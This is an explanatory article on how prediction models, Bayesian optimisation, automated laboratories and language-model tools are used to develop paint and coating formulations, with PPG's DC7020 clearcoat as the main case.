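Chemists used generative models to design molecules before applying them to recipes, but the methods don't transfer directly. A molecule is one connected structure, and software can reject many impossible ones with simple rules, such as a carbon atom forming at most four bonds. A recipe is a list of separate ingredients, so the program has to choose which ones to include and set a continuous amount for each, with the amounts adding up to 100%.

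The number of possible ingredient combinations is enormous, even without considering amounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (Tac and Kuhl, 2026) describes a collection of 2,216 burger recipes that use 146 ingredients in total. Including or leaving out each ingredient gives 2¹⁴⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴³, possible combinations.

The order of the ingredients in the list also shouldn't matter, but it affects a model that reads text from left to right. Zohair and colleagues therefore trained their model on every possible ordering of each recipe's ingredients, which gives 720 versions of a six-part electrolyte. They filled the empty places in shorter recipes with water at a concentration of zero.

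A chemist can nearly always mix a recipe of known ingredients, but the written recipe doesn't show whether the liquid will turn hazy, separate or gel. *Hierarchical generative modeling for the design of multi-component systems* (2026) describes a similar problem at a much smaller scale, in the design of groups of molecules to surround a chemical reaction. The researchers used a generative model for the individual molecules and a genetic algorithm to arrange them, because generating a whole group that stays stable is much harder than generating single molecules. A paint company that wanted a new resin could divide the work in the same way, using one model to propose the resin and another to build a recipe around it.

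### Choosing between drying time and gloss

The fastest clearcoat and the glossiest one will usually have different recipes. Chemists can compare the options with a Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

Here are four invented candidates with their predicted results:

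| Candidate | Bake at 60°C | Gloss | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 min | 86 | Yes |
| B | 8 min | 90 | Yes |
| C | 12 min | 89 | No, B is faster and glossier |
| D | 20 min | 93 | Yes |

The front eliminates C but doesn't choose between the other three. If the specification requires a gloss of 88, A fails and B is the fastest that passes. Otherwise, the team has to decide how much gloss a minute is worth. With a value of $w$ gloss units per minute, the score is

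$$\text{score} = \text{gloss} - w \times \text{minutes}$$

D is the best choice if $w$ is below 0.25, B is best between 0.25 and about 1.33, and A is best above that. A busy repair shop and a restorer of classic cars could reasonably choose different products from the same list. The predictions also have errors, and if the typical error in gloss is 3 units, the one-unit gap between B and C means little. A careful team might keep C as a reserve, especially if it uses a different resin.

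Pareto fronts become less useful as the number of goals grows. Among 1,000 random candidates whose properties vary independently, about 7 will be on the front if there are two goals, and about 765 if there are ten. A practical approach is therefore to treat most properties as pass-or-fail limits and trade off only two or three. PPG's brief would suit this approach, with Oxsol and VOC content as limits and drying time and finish as goals.

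### Combinations chemists would not try

Connor and Jun Deng both say that AI shows chemists options they would otherwise miss, and Connor adds that it lets PPG "land in a space that we haven't been in". Both know the project well, but they work for PPG, which is promoting it.

Untried recipes are easy to find. If PPG had tested a million clearcoats, it would have covered only one in 100 billion of the 10¹⁷ recipes in the example above. Nearly any random recipe would therefore be new, though most would be bad. Saying that the AI found a good recipe that chemists would have missed is a stronger claim than saying the recipe is new. PPG could test the stronger claim by giving the same brief to experienced formulators who haven't seen the AI's recipe, but it hasn't reported doing so.

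The electrolyte study offers some independent evidence. One of its new recipes combined solvents from five chemical classes, while the published recipes in its data used at most three. That new recipe conducted about as well as the best published electrolyte with the same salt. Another, with the salt LiFSI, reached a conductivity of 19.14 millisiemens per centimetre, 82% higher than the best in the data for that salt.

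The study's largest gain, 172% for the salt LiDFOB, is less impressive than it looks because the training data had only two recipes with that salt, both with the same single solvent, which made the baseline easy to beat. Zohair and colleagues also cite recent work by other chemists on LiDFOB with one of the solvents their model chose, so that pairing wasn't a new idea. It does count in the model's favour that it chose the pairing without having any data on it.

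If chemists' habits keep them from seeing good recipes, as PPG suggests, the bounds they set may exclude the same recipes from the search. A maximum of 0.3% catalyst, for example, might reflect a real chemical limit, or it might only mean that nobody at the company has tried more. PPG could check by loosening one bound at a time and making a few panels with recipes just outside the old limit.

### When a search finds the model's mistakes

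The main reason for keeping bounds is that a search picks the highest predictions, and a prediction can be high because the recipe is good or because the model is wrong. Generating more recipes can therefore raise the top prediction without producing a better recipe. Suppose all the candidates have a true gloss of 85, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The top prediction would be between 92 and 93 with 100 candidates, and around 97 with 10,000.

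Real candidates do differ, so a high prediction still means something. If their true gloss has an average of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of $e$, then a candidate with a prediction of $p$ should on average have a true gloss of

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(p - m)$$

If gloss averages 80 with a spread of 4, and the model's error is 3, a paint with a predicted gloss of 95 has an expected gloss of 89.6. The electrolyte results fit this pattern, as nine of the 16 recipes failed after the model predicted that all would pass. Moquin claims only "directional accuracy" for PPG's AI, and it is reasonable to treat such predictions as directional.

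A model's errors tend to be largest far from its data, where a search for extreme results is likely to go. For example, the simple neural network's prediction of six minutes at 0.6% catalyst was unsupported. Errors in the data can also mislead a search. The Tokyo model favoured concentrated paints with little solvent, and the researchers suspect that this was partly due to how they had corrected the light measurements.

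Bounds are the simplest protection, and a team can calculate them from its own successful products. *Physics-guided inverse design of Co-based superalloys using machine learning and multi-objective optimization* (2026) applies this to metal alloys. For each chemical descriptor $d$, it keeps a candidate only if

$$\mu - k\sigma \le d \le \mu + k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation among the best quarter of the alloys in the training data. If a company's best clearcoats had an average isocyanate-to-hydroxyl ratio of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, setting $k$ to 2 would allow ratios from 0.97 to 1.13. A smaller $k$ is safer but keeps the search closer to existing products.

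Limiting each ingredient separately can still allow combinations that appear nowhere in the data. For example, a recipe might combine the highest permitted catalyst level with the slowest permitted solvent. *Incremental Transformer for Surrogate-Based Inverse Design of Geopolymer Mixtures* (2026), a study of a type of low-cement concrete, compares a search without limits, one with physical limits, and one that also checks whether each whole recipe resembles the known mixes.

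Another protection is to rank candidates by a cautious estimate. For the catalyst example, the Gaussian process predicted 18 ± 3 minutes at 0.27% and 23 ± 12 minutes at 0.6%. A cautious ranking compares the slow ends of these ranges and puts the 0.27% recipe first, at 21 minutes against 35. The 0.6% recipe comes first if the team compares the fast ends, at 11 minutes against 15. The cautious ranking suits a team that needs a product soon, while the optimistic one helps a team choose the experiment that would improve the model most. Some teams do both, and *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* (2026) describes batches that combine top-ranked recipes with others meant to show where the model predicts poorly.

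A cautious cut-off can also exclude a team's best result. The model predicted only 10.52 for the LiFSI electrolyte that measured 19.14, barely above the threshold of 10. The model's typical error was about 28%. If the IBM team had required predictions to clear the threshold by that margin, the cut-off would have been about 12.8, and the team would not have made this electrolyte.

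## Testing formulations and learning from the results

The IBM team had to mix its LiFSI electrolyte and measure it to find out how well it conducted. Paint chemists have to test their candidates too, and the tests take longer because a paint film keeps changing for days after it is sprayed. PPG hasn't published its test schedule for DC7020, so the procedures and times below are typical of the refinish trade.

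### Mixing, spraying and baking

The chemist weighs out the resin solution, solvents and additives, stirs them and lets the bubbles rise, which takes an hour or two. The pot life starts when she adds the hardener. She measures the viscosity immediately and then at regular intervals. A common rule is that the pot life ends when the viscosity has doubled. For a product with a four-hour pot life, such as DC5050, this test alone takes half a working day.

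She then sprays the mixture over panels that already have a basecoat. If the solvent's slow movement through the film limits drying, the drying time grows with the square of the thickness, so a coat that is 20% too thick takes 44% longer to dry. That error could hide the whole difference in drying time between two candidates. Laboratories therefore fix the thickness in advance. For example, a PCI article on waterborne resins specifies a wet film of 3 mils (76 micrometres) for its drying test.

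To check for popping, the chemist can spray one panel with a film that gets thicker from one end to the other. After baking the panel for 5 to 30 minutes, she records the film thickness at which blisters begin.

### What the tests measure

| Test | What it measures | Time for the test | Usual wait beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry time | When dust, a finger or masking tape stops marking the film | Minutes after a bake, up to a day at room temperature | None |
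| Gloss | Light reflected at a set angle, compared with polished black glass | Seconds | None, then repeated after a week |
| Hardness | How long a pendulum swings on the film | 1–4 minutes | 1 day, then repeated after a week |
| Adhesion | How much of a grid cut into the film comes off with tape | 5 minutes | A week, often followed by 10 days in a humidity cabinet |
| Chemical resistance | Damage from petrol, brake fluid, acid or solvent | Minutes to 24 hours | A week |
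| Accelerated weathering | Lost gloss, yellowing and cracks under strong lamps and water spray | 1,000–3,000 hours (6 weeks to 4 months) | A week |
| Outdoor weathering | The same damage in natural sun and rain | 1–5 years or more | A week |

Chemists wait mostly for the cure to finish and the last solvent to evaporate. A panel's gloss might fall from 91 units on the day of the bake to 86 a week later. To test the cure directly, the chemist rubs the film with a cloth soaked in strong solvent and counts the strokes until the film softens. A film that has dried but not cured softens almost at once.

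AI can reduce the number of recipes that need testing, or estimate a late result from an early one, but it doesn't shorten any of these tests. A recipe suggested by a model still needs a week to cure and months under the lamps, like any other. A team might predict the one-week hardness from the one-day reading and start its next batch early, for example, but the candidate still has to pass the one-week test.

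Teams also save time by running the quick tests first. Of 40 candidates, perhaps ten have acceptable drying and gloss on the first day, and only the best three go on to weathering. This works only if the quick results predict the slow ones well. *High-Throughput Industrial Coatings Research at The Dow Chemical Company* describes automated tests of cure speed, scratch resistance and pot life that correlate well with the traditional tests but don't necessarily copy them. The American Coatings Association, an industry body, reports that laboratories have to calibrate each quick method against the standard one. Customers' specifications usually name the standard test, so the final candidates still have to go through it.

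### How a result changes the model

The team adds each tested panel to the data as a new row and retrains the model. In the invented catalyst example, the Gaussian process had no data above 0.3% catalyst, so it predicted that a clearcoat with 0.6% would be touch-dry in 23 ± 12 minutes. If the chemist makes that recipe and it dries in 16 minutes, the model retrained with the same settings predicts 16 ± 2 minutes at 0.6%. At 0.7%, which nobody has tried, the prediction changes from 23 ± 12 to 19 ± 9 minutes. If the panel also blisters, the training data for the finish model now includes an example of that failure, which the old records lacked.

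The team then has to choose what to spray next. Bayesian optimisation makes this choice by weighing predicted performance against uncertainty. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which software fits a model to the results so far, scores every possible experiment and picks the highest-scoring one. The laboratory runs that experiment, adds the result and repeats the cycle until the results stop improving or one is good enough.

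### Expected improvement

The most common score is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which an experiment should beat the best result so far. For a cure time, where lower is better:

$$\text{EI} = \mathrm{E}\bigl[\max(0,\ \text{best time so far} - \text{new time})\bigr]$$

Suppose the best clearcoat so far cures in 8 minutes. The model predicts 7 minutes for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 9 minutes for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, a prediction $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a best time $b$ give

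$$\text{EI} = (b - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{b - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$ and $\varphi(z)$ is the curve's height there. For A, $z$ is 2, and for B it is −0.25:

$$\text{EI}_A = 1 \times 0.977 + 0.5 \times 0.054 \approx 1.00$$

$$\text{EI}_B = -1 \times 0.401 + 4 \times 0.387 \approx 1.15$$

The laboratory therefore tests B first, although the model expects it to be slower than the clearcoat the team already has.

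| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating 8 minutes | 98% | 40% |
| Average gain when it does | 1.03 min | 2.85 min |
| Expected improvement | 1.00 min | 1.15 min |
| Chance of curing in under 5 minutes | about 1 in 30,000 | 16% |

B ranks first because EI counts any result worse than the current 8-minute clearcoat as zero improvement. If B takes 20 minutes to cure, the team loses one experiment but still has the 8-minute clearcoat. A wide spread of possible cure times therefore makes large gains more likely without adding a penalty for large losses. A is nearly certain to cut the cure time, but only by about a minute, so it would have almost no chance of meeting a five-minute target. If the team needed 7.5 minutes by Friday, it would do better to ignore EI and test A, which has an 84% chance of reaching that target, compared with 35% for B.

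The bell curve also gives B a 1% chance of having a negative cure time, which is impossible. Removing that part of the curve and rescaling the rest lowers B's score to 1.04, still just ahead of A's.

But this order depends on the model's assumptions. B may be so unlike past recipes that its predicted 9 minutes is little more than the model's default value. Wakabayashi and Otsuka show that changing this default affects how readily a search tries unfamiliar recipes. If the default were 10 minutes, B's score would fall to 0.79 and A would go first.

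### Using the method for paint

A clearcoat that cures quickly but then blisters is useless, so cure time can't be the only measure. One common method is to multiply a formulation's expected improvement (EI) by its chance of passing the other tests. If formulation A has a 95% chance of an acceptable finish and B only 50%, their scores become 0.95 and 0.57, and A is tested first. Wakabayashi and Otsuka say that defining the goal sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm.

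A paint laboratory also sprays several panels at a time, but plain EI picks only one recipe. If the software also picked the recipe with the next highest score, it might choose one almost identical to B. Some versions avoid this by temporarily assuming a result for B. If that assumption cut the near-copy's standard deviation from 4 minutes to 1, its EI would drop from 1.15 to 0.08, and A would be chosen second. The same method lets a team choose new recipes while older panels are still curing.

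Citrine Informatics' *Why Bayesian Optimization Can Fall Short for Materials Innovation* points out that a formulator may have 30 to 50 raw materials, many of them incompatible, so a small change in the recipe can abruptly alter the result. This objection is fair for the simplest form of Bayesian optimization, which assumes that similar recipes behave similarly. However, Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe versions that handle ingredient choices, forbidden combinations and failed experiments.

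No public account says whether PPG used Bayesian optimisation for DC7020.

### PPG's low-VOC clearcoat

PPG has described one case of adding new results to an existing model. Chemical Processing reported in 2026 that a second project, a low-VOC clearcoat, was under way. The magazine says the team easily added new data to the model behind DC7020, which widened the range of formulas it could predict. The team used the model to find three resins and a range of proportions ("a suggested formulation window") that gave the desired properties.

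PPG probably needed the new data. It hasn't said which VOC limit it is aiming for, but the strictest US rule for clearcoats allows 250 grams per litre. If a clearcoat used ordinary solvent, with a density of 870 grams per litre, and no exempt solvent, at most 29% of its volume could be solvent. The other 71% would have to be solids, compared with 41 to 42% in DC5050. Few of PPG's older refinish clears are likely to come close to 71%, so the old data alone would be a poor guide.

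Adding acetone, which is exempt from the VOC limit, would allow a thinner mixture. PCI suggests replacing some of the butyl acetate with slower-evaporating solvents to counter the defects acetone causes while staying within the limit. Results from the first project could still help with the hardeners, catalysts and additives that both products share.

A range of suitable formulas is more useful to a factory than a single recipe. If a clearcoat passes with anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% catalyst, a factory aiming for 0.20% can make a small weighing error and the clearcoat will still pass. Ordinary design-of-experiments software can also find such a range without AI. A case study in PCI applies this kind of software to a clearcoat and describes how it finds "sweet spots" that meet every specification.

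Chemical Processing doesn't make clear whether the team had measured the desired properties or only predicted them. It also doesn't say how many panels the team made or how long the work would have taken with a new model. The project is therefore evidence that PPG could reuse its model, but it doesn't show how much time that saved.

PPG doesn't appear to have launched a product from this project by early December 2026. The closest match is VC8605, a low-VOC clearcoat for exposed carbon fibre, which PPG announced on 2 June in *New Product Announcement U.S* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention AI or the earlier clearcoat.

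### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one for liquid products, the Autonomous Formulation Laboratory. Chemical engineer Peter Beaucage explains in NIST's *Robots and AI Are Working Together to Bring You Better Medicines, Shampoo* that a robot mixes samples of about 30 microlitres. The laboratory then uses X-rays or neutrons to see how the molecules are arranged, and the software picks the next mixture.

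*Autonomous Small-Angle Scattering for Accelerated Soft Material Formulation Optimization* (Martin, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) describes using this laboratory on a problem much like removing Oxsol. The researchers mapped a mixture of water, salt, oil and a soap-like polymer, then replaced the petroleum-based oil with natural limonene and mapped it again. The software concentrated its measurements around the boundaries where the liquid's structure changed. The researchers estimate that an even grid could have required up to 25 times as many measurements for the same precision.

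The factor of 25 is a worst-case estimate, since the researchers didn't run the full grid in the laboratory. It is plausible because three ingredients varied independently, and a grid three times as fine in each direction needs 27 times as many points. The researchers also compared the methods in simulations, repeating each seven times. The best method selected mixtures with uncertain results most of the time and random ones for 20% of its tests, which kept it from repeatedly measuring the same region.

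NIST's results describe the structure of a liquid, not how a paint performs. At the wet thickness of DC5050, 30 microlitres would cover less than 4 square centimetres. Beaucage says the laboratory took hours to solve a drug company's formulation problem that might otherwise have taken months, but that companies still have to test their products.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports exact numbers of experiments for a simpler task, in which a robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target colour. The robot ran six campaigns of 48 experiments, each lasting about four hours. Bayesian optimisation chose the mixtures in three campaigns, and an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5 chose them in the other three.

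| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 experiments | 10 experiments |
| 2 | 34 experiments | 23 experiments |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 experiments |

The agent needed 52% fewer experiments for the first target and 32% fewer for the second, or 11 fewer each time. Much of that difference may come from the starting mixtures. The Bayesian method started with 12 random mixtures, while the agent started with five well-spaced ones: an equal blend and the four pure liquids. Each method was also run only once per target. A fairer comparison would start both methods with the same mixtures and repeat every campaign several times.

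*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies from across the field and found that experiments chosen by software typically reached a given result with one-sixth as many tests as the comparison method. If one recipe in 100 were good enough, a laboratory picking at random would need 69 tests for a 50% chance of finding one. With one-sixth as many tests, it would need about 12.

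However, the studies most often compared the software with choosing recipes at random, which a PPG chemist wouldn't do, and few compared it with human experts. One solar-cell project used a better baseline, a standard design that spreads experiments evenly. Within 85 tests, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing films as that design did. In a longer simulation, it also beat changing one variable at a time, which is closer to how many paint chemists work.

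Several coatings suppliers have automated the testing of real films. BASF's *Newsletter Resins & Additives for Coatings* (2021) describes a line designed to test around 200 coated plates a day, with separate scanners for the surface, mechanical properties and defects. Chemspeed, which makes laboratory equipment, says on its page *Solutions for Paints, Coatings & Adhesives R&D and QC* that the additives company BYK can screen up to 220 paint samples a day. These figures are capacities, and neither BASF nor BYK says how much sooner automation lets it finish a product.

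### Whether testing now sets the pace

Ece Karaarslan of Citrine, which sells software for choosing experiments, told European Coatings that data analysis now takes less than an hour and that "experimental capacity is the rate limiting factor" (Bauersachs, 2026, *Low-VOC and AI*). Her claim suits Citrine's business, because choosing experiments well is more valuable when laboratory time is scarce.

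A simple calculation still supports her claim. If paint samples take a day to prepare and a week to cure, an hour of analysis is about 0.5% of the total time. Qin and colleagues could run 48 experiments in four hours because a dye doesn't need to cure. A paint laboratory that tested one recipe at a time, at eight days each, would need more than a year to run as many.

The slow tests also limit how much time better software can save. Suppose a project needs 12 eight-day rounds of experiments followed by 2,000 hours (83 days) of accelerated weathering, for a total of 179 days. Cutting the rounds from 12 to two would reduce the total to 99 days, which is still more than half the original time. Starting the weathering test on a promising early recipe would save more time, but the team would have to restart the test if the recipe changed.

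Buying robots lets a company test more recipes at once, but each film still needs a week to cure. If BASF's line sent all 200 plates a day to a 2,000-hour weathering test, more than 16,000 would be in testing at any time. At about 50 panels per cabinet, that would take over 300 cabinets. Even a highly automated laboratory therefore has to choose a few candidates for the long tests.

Karaarslan also assumes that the company already has a working model. PPG spent several years building its digital twins, so a paint maker whose records are scattered across old notebooks may spend longer preparing its data than running the first rounds of testing.

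## What generative AI and language models contributed

In 2025 PPG gave its scientists a generative AI system called Knowledge Navigator, which seems to help them find the company's existing knowledge. The DC7020 clearcoat most likely came from PPG's prediction models and digital twins. Chemical Processing describes Knowledge Navigator as the key tool for finding the formulation, but the dates make that unlikely.

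### Knowledge Navigator

PPG built the system for its science and technology group. It draws on the lab books, data sheets, reports and quality records that the company keeps in separate places. Groups across PPG can use it, with restrictions on what each can see.

Keith Moquin told Chemical Processing that the system's monthly users had grown from about 100 to 500 since its launch in October 2025. About 350 people work at the research centre the magazine visited, so some of the 500 must work elsewhere. The figure doesn't measure how often people use the system or how good its answers are.

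The archive search that PPG describes on its website may be Knowledge Navigator, though the page doesn't use that name. PPG says the search helps prevent "redundant experiments".

### How such a tool answers a question

PPG hasn't published Knowledge Navigator's design. Most tools of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a company's documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The University of Utah offers to build such tools for companies, for example a chatbot that summarises results from old reports.

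Cardinal Peak's *Generative AI for R&D* describes document-search software that the engineering firm built for Covestro, a German maker of polymers and isocyanates. The software reads PDFs, slides and Word files, and separates text from tables and chemical diagrams. It then splits each document into passages, keeping each formula with its results. If a formula and its gloss reading were in different passages, a search might find only one of them.

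The software next turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the scientist's question and looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration. Suppose a chemist asks which clearcoats blistered, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A passage about popping has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and one about delivery dates has (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to the question are 0.96 and 0.36, so the software retrieves the passage about popping, which a plain keyword search would miss because it never uses the word "blister".

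The software then gives the language model the question and the best passages, usually with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite each one. In Cardinal Peak's example, a scientist asks how a formulation performed at 80°C, and the model receives the paragraphs with that temperature data. Covestro's model runs in a private installation.

Zhang, Gyamfi and colleagues (2025) describe Procter & Gamble's research assistant, ScienceSage, as a prototype that stores knowledge both as vectors and as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The graph might link a clearcoat to its hardener and the hardener to its supplier. A chemist could then ask which failed clearcoats used that supplier's hardeners, even if no single document mentions both the failure and the supplier.

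### How it goes wrong

Search errors can cause wrong answers. If the software finds each relevant passage 90% of the time and an answer needs three, it will find all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³). The language model may still write a confident-sounding answer from the passages it has. It may also rely on a data sheet that PPG has since replaced.

Questions about the whole archive are a particular problem. If a chemist asks for the average gloss of every clearcoat with 0.2% catalyst and the software retrieves only ten passages, the model will average ten results even though the archive may hold hundreds. A database query would give a better answer, and some assistants can run one.

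Access restrictions can cause a similar error. A chemist who isn't allowed to see another group's failed tests may read that an additive has "no recorded problems". The restriction is reasonable, but the answer should include a warning that she can see only part of the record.

The language model can also misread the right passage or cite a real passage for a claim it doesn't support. References let the chemist check the original report, which she should do before spending a week on panels.

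CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that indexes chemical research, warned in the GPT-3 era that language models could handle specific, nuanced scientific information poorly. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even an excellent model has no access to the result of an unpublished PPG test unless the system retrieves it. A company therefore still needs good records and a good way to search them.

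Asking a chatbot for a new paint recipe is riskier than asking it to find an existing one. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce a different recipe each time, and fluent writing doesn't show that the paint will cure. UL Prospector considers AI agents tailored to chemistry or coatings more helpful for this work than general ones.

### Whether Knowledge Navigator found the clearcoat

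| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Several years before the request | PPG builds digital twins of its products and adds rules from chemistry | NAM |
| About January 2025 | PPG asks the AI for a quick-drying clearcoat | NAM |
| March 2025 | DC7020 goes on sale | Doble |
| 7 May 2025 | PPG announces the US launch | PPG |
| Autumn 2025 | PPG develops Knowledge Navigator | Chemical Processing |
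| October 2025 | PPG launches Knowledge Navigator | Chemical Processing |
| January 2026 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports on the clearcoat | NAM |

The first request probably came before January 2025, which would widen the gap. Even going by the later launch date PPG gives, DC7020 was on the market nearly five months before Knowledge Navigator went into use.

Chemical Processing probably confused Knowledge Navigator with the digital twin. The magazine goes on to describe the twin, which could have found a clearcoat without Knowledge Navigator. PPG may have had a prototype of the platform that helped chemists search old records during the project, but nobody has reported one, and the magazine dates both the platform's development and its launch to autumn 2025.

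PPG's wording leaves some doubt about whether generative AI helped develop the clearcoat. In his foreword to the 2025 sustainability report, chief executive Tim Knavish mentions digital twins, then says PPG used "generative AI and large language models" to speed up development and field applications. The next sentence begins "These efforts resulted in the launch" of the clearcoat, which, read literally, gives generative AI part of the credit. But later in that sentence he credits "AI and machine learning", and a chief executive's letter is not a reliable source for which program did what.

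In his article for Coatings World, Brad Budde credits machine learning models and digital twins with speeding up formulation work and doesn't mention generative AI.

One second-hand account of the *Journal* article calls PPG's system deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Neither NAM's digest, which quotes the article, nor Doble's commentary uses that word. The label wouldn't show whether the system uses a language model. A trained prediction model is normally deterministic, but a program that uses one to score randomly chosen recipes can give different results on each run. A language model can also be deterministic if it always outputs the most likely next word.

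From the dates, it seems that PPG used its prediction models and digital twins to find DC7020, and that Knowledge Navigator came later. Knowledge Navigator could have helped with the low-VOC clearcoat that followed, but Chemical Processing credits the digital twin with that progress too.

### What "generative" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "generative", which people use for three different things.

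In everyday use, "generative AI" usually refers to systems that write text, such as ChatGPT. Knowledge Navigator is generative in this sense if it works like other AI research assistants. No public account describes a language model writing the recipe for DC7020.

Researchers also use "generative" for models that learn the pattern of existing recipes and sample new ones from it, such as variational autoencoders and diffusion models. Suppose 80% of a company's past clearcoats use catalyst X and 20% use catalyst Y. If a model learned this pattern and had no other guidance, about 80% of its new recipes would contain X. PPG hasn't reported using this kind of model.

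Loosely, "generative" covers any program that proposes candidate recipes. A random search that allowed both catalysts would use each in about half its recipes, because the company's habits don't influence it. CoatingsTech (2024), the magazine of the American Coatings Association, describes a more directed method using FormuSense, a program from the software company ProSensus. A model trained on past tests predicts a coating's properties, and numerical optimisation adjusts the recipe until the predictions are as close as possible to the target.

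For DC7020, the public evidence supports calling PPG's models generative only in this loosest sense, because PPG says only that they generate thousands of formulas within limits set by chemists. An ordinary search especially needs such limits, since it has no other way to tell which recipes are sensible. The limits therefore suggest an ordinary search but don't prove it, because chemists can also set limits on a diffusion model.

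DyStar, a chemicals company, says AI helped it design new molecules, which PPG has not said about its clearcoat. DyStar had spent nearly a year on a new silicone defoamer, an additive that breaks up foam in paint, and kept reaching dead ends. According to PCI, the company then introduced a custom GPT trained on polymer chemistry, and its chemist began generating structures that, in the words of DyStar's Haltom, "he never would have arrived at otherwise". Within four months the company had some of the best candidates Haltom had seen. The chemist had also learned from nearly a year of failures, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from the model.

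### How Dow turned painters' comments into data

Language models can also help with testing, where much of the evidence is what people say about the paint. A painter may say that a paint rolls on smoothly or sounds loud under the roller, but a prediction model can't use these remarks until someone converts them into numbers. *AI-Powered Coatings* (Liew, Wang and Killian, 2026) describes two studies of wall paint in which Dow's researchers used a language model to do this.

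In the first study, the team filmed a painter as he rolled paints onto drywall and commented on viscosity, noise, appearance and ease of application. The paints contained different rheology modifiers, which are additives that control how a liquid flows. Researchers had previously watched such videos, written down the remarks and entered their interpretations in a spreadsheet, but they didn't always interpret the same remark the same way.

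The team gave a language model about 160 videos, each two to five minutes long, with a prompt that defined every performance category. The model picked out the parts of each transcript that belonged to a category and assigned a rating. The team then averaged the ratings to find the best paint. The highest-rated additive combinations were Acrysol RM-3030 with either RM-725 or RM-735BF, all Dow products. An expert who assessed the results by hand reached the same conclusion.

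That is encouraging, but agreeing on the winner is easier than agreeing on every rating, and Liew and colleagues don't report how often the model and the expert gave the same score. The videos total 5 to 13 hours, so the model saves a modest amount of time on a single viewing. Consistency may be the bigger benefit, because the team can apply the same definitions to every video and rerun the analysis if it changes a definition.

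Averaging also hides a choice about what matters. Here are invented ratings out of five for two paints:

| | Paint A | Paint B |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | 4 | 4 |
| Quiet application | 5 | 2 |
| Appearance | 3 | 5 |
| Ease of application | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.75 |

The formula ranks paint A above paint B because A is quiet, although B looks much better. A language model can apply the formula without error and still choose the wrong paint for a customer who cares mostly about appearance.

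In the second study, a blind trial, four professional contractors compared experimental paints made with Dow binders (the resins that hold a paint together) against commercial paints with traditional binders, and the team wrote down their comments. The language model identified comparisons such as "better than" or "not as smooth as", determined which paint each one favoured and gave it a score. Its prompt also listed technical terms for the qualities of a good paint.

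Dow treated scores below 0.5 as showing no meaningful difference, a cut-off based on expert judgement and patterns in the data. Both test paints scored below 0.5 in every category, so Dow concluded that they performed about as well as the standard. The first scored slightly better than the second.

Four contractors are too few to rule out a real difference between the paints. Even if 70% of all painters would prefer the first test paint to the standard, there is only a 24% chance that all four in the trial would. The language model made the comments easier to compare, but they still came from only four people. The result is better evidence that the method works on real comments than that the paints are equal.

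A refinish company could use the same method on comments from body shops, but it would need a new prompt because some terms mean different things in the two trades. House painters use "flashing" to mean patches of uneven sheen, a defect, while car painters usually use it to mean solvent evaporating between coats, a normal step. A model given Dow's wall-paint definitions might therefore count a routine remark about a clearcoat as a complaint. PPG says it uses language models in "field applications", but it hasn't reported analysing painters' comments on DC7020 this way.

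### Who counts as the inventor

Only people can be inventors under US patent law, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The US Patent and Trademark Office issued revised guidance in November 2025 that treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment. A person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that based inventorship on whether a person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI.

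For a clearcoat like DC7020, the chemists who set the limits, chose the recipe and worked out how to make it perform could reasonably claim to be inventors. Their claim would be weaker if a program supplied the whole recipe and they only confirmed that it worked. The guidance has no special rule for that case, so the ordinary test of conception applies.

Inventorship is simpler when the invention is the prediction method itself. *Blended Descriptor Based Modeling of Highly Formulated Products* (Arturo, Braun and colleagues, 2024) is a patent application for a way to sort paint ingredients into classes, add chemical descriptors, predict a property and adjust the formula. It names seven people, and there is no obvious reason to credit the software they designed.

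PPG has patented software for analysing coatings, though the clearest examples concern colour. *Systems and methods for determining a coating formulation* (Beymore, 2020) describes a Bayesian process for identifying the pigments in a coating that a shop wants to match. PPG applied for that patent in 2013, long before the clearcoat project, and a clearcoat contains no colour pigment. Patent Leaderboard's *Paul M. Beymore* lists 14 PPG patents under Beymore's name, the latest from January 2024. Their titles mention colour matching and "rapid coating composition determinations".

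A newer PPG patent application, filed in November 2024, covers ways to index custom-made coatings in a database. According to Prosecution Insights' *Techniques for Indexing Custom-Made Coatings Within a Database*, the examiner's first response objected that the idea may be ineligible for a patent and may be obvious. PPG can still answer both objections, and this examiner has granted 521 of the 696 applications he has resolved. The application's title suggests a system for organising records rather than creating paint formulations.

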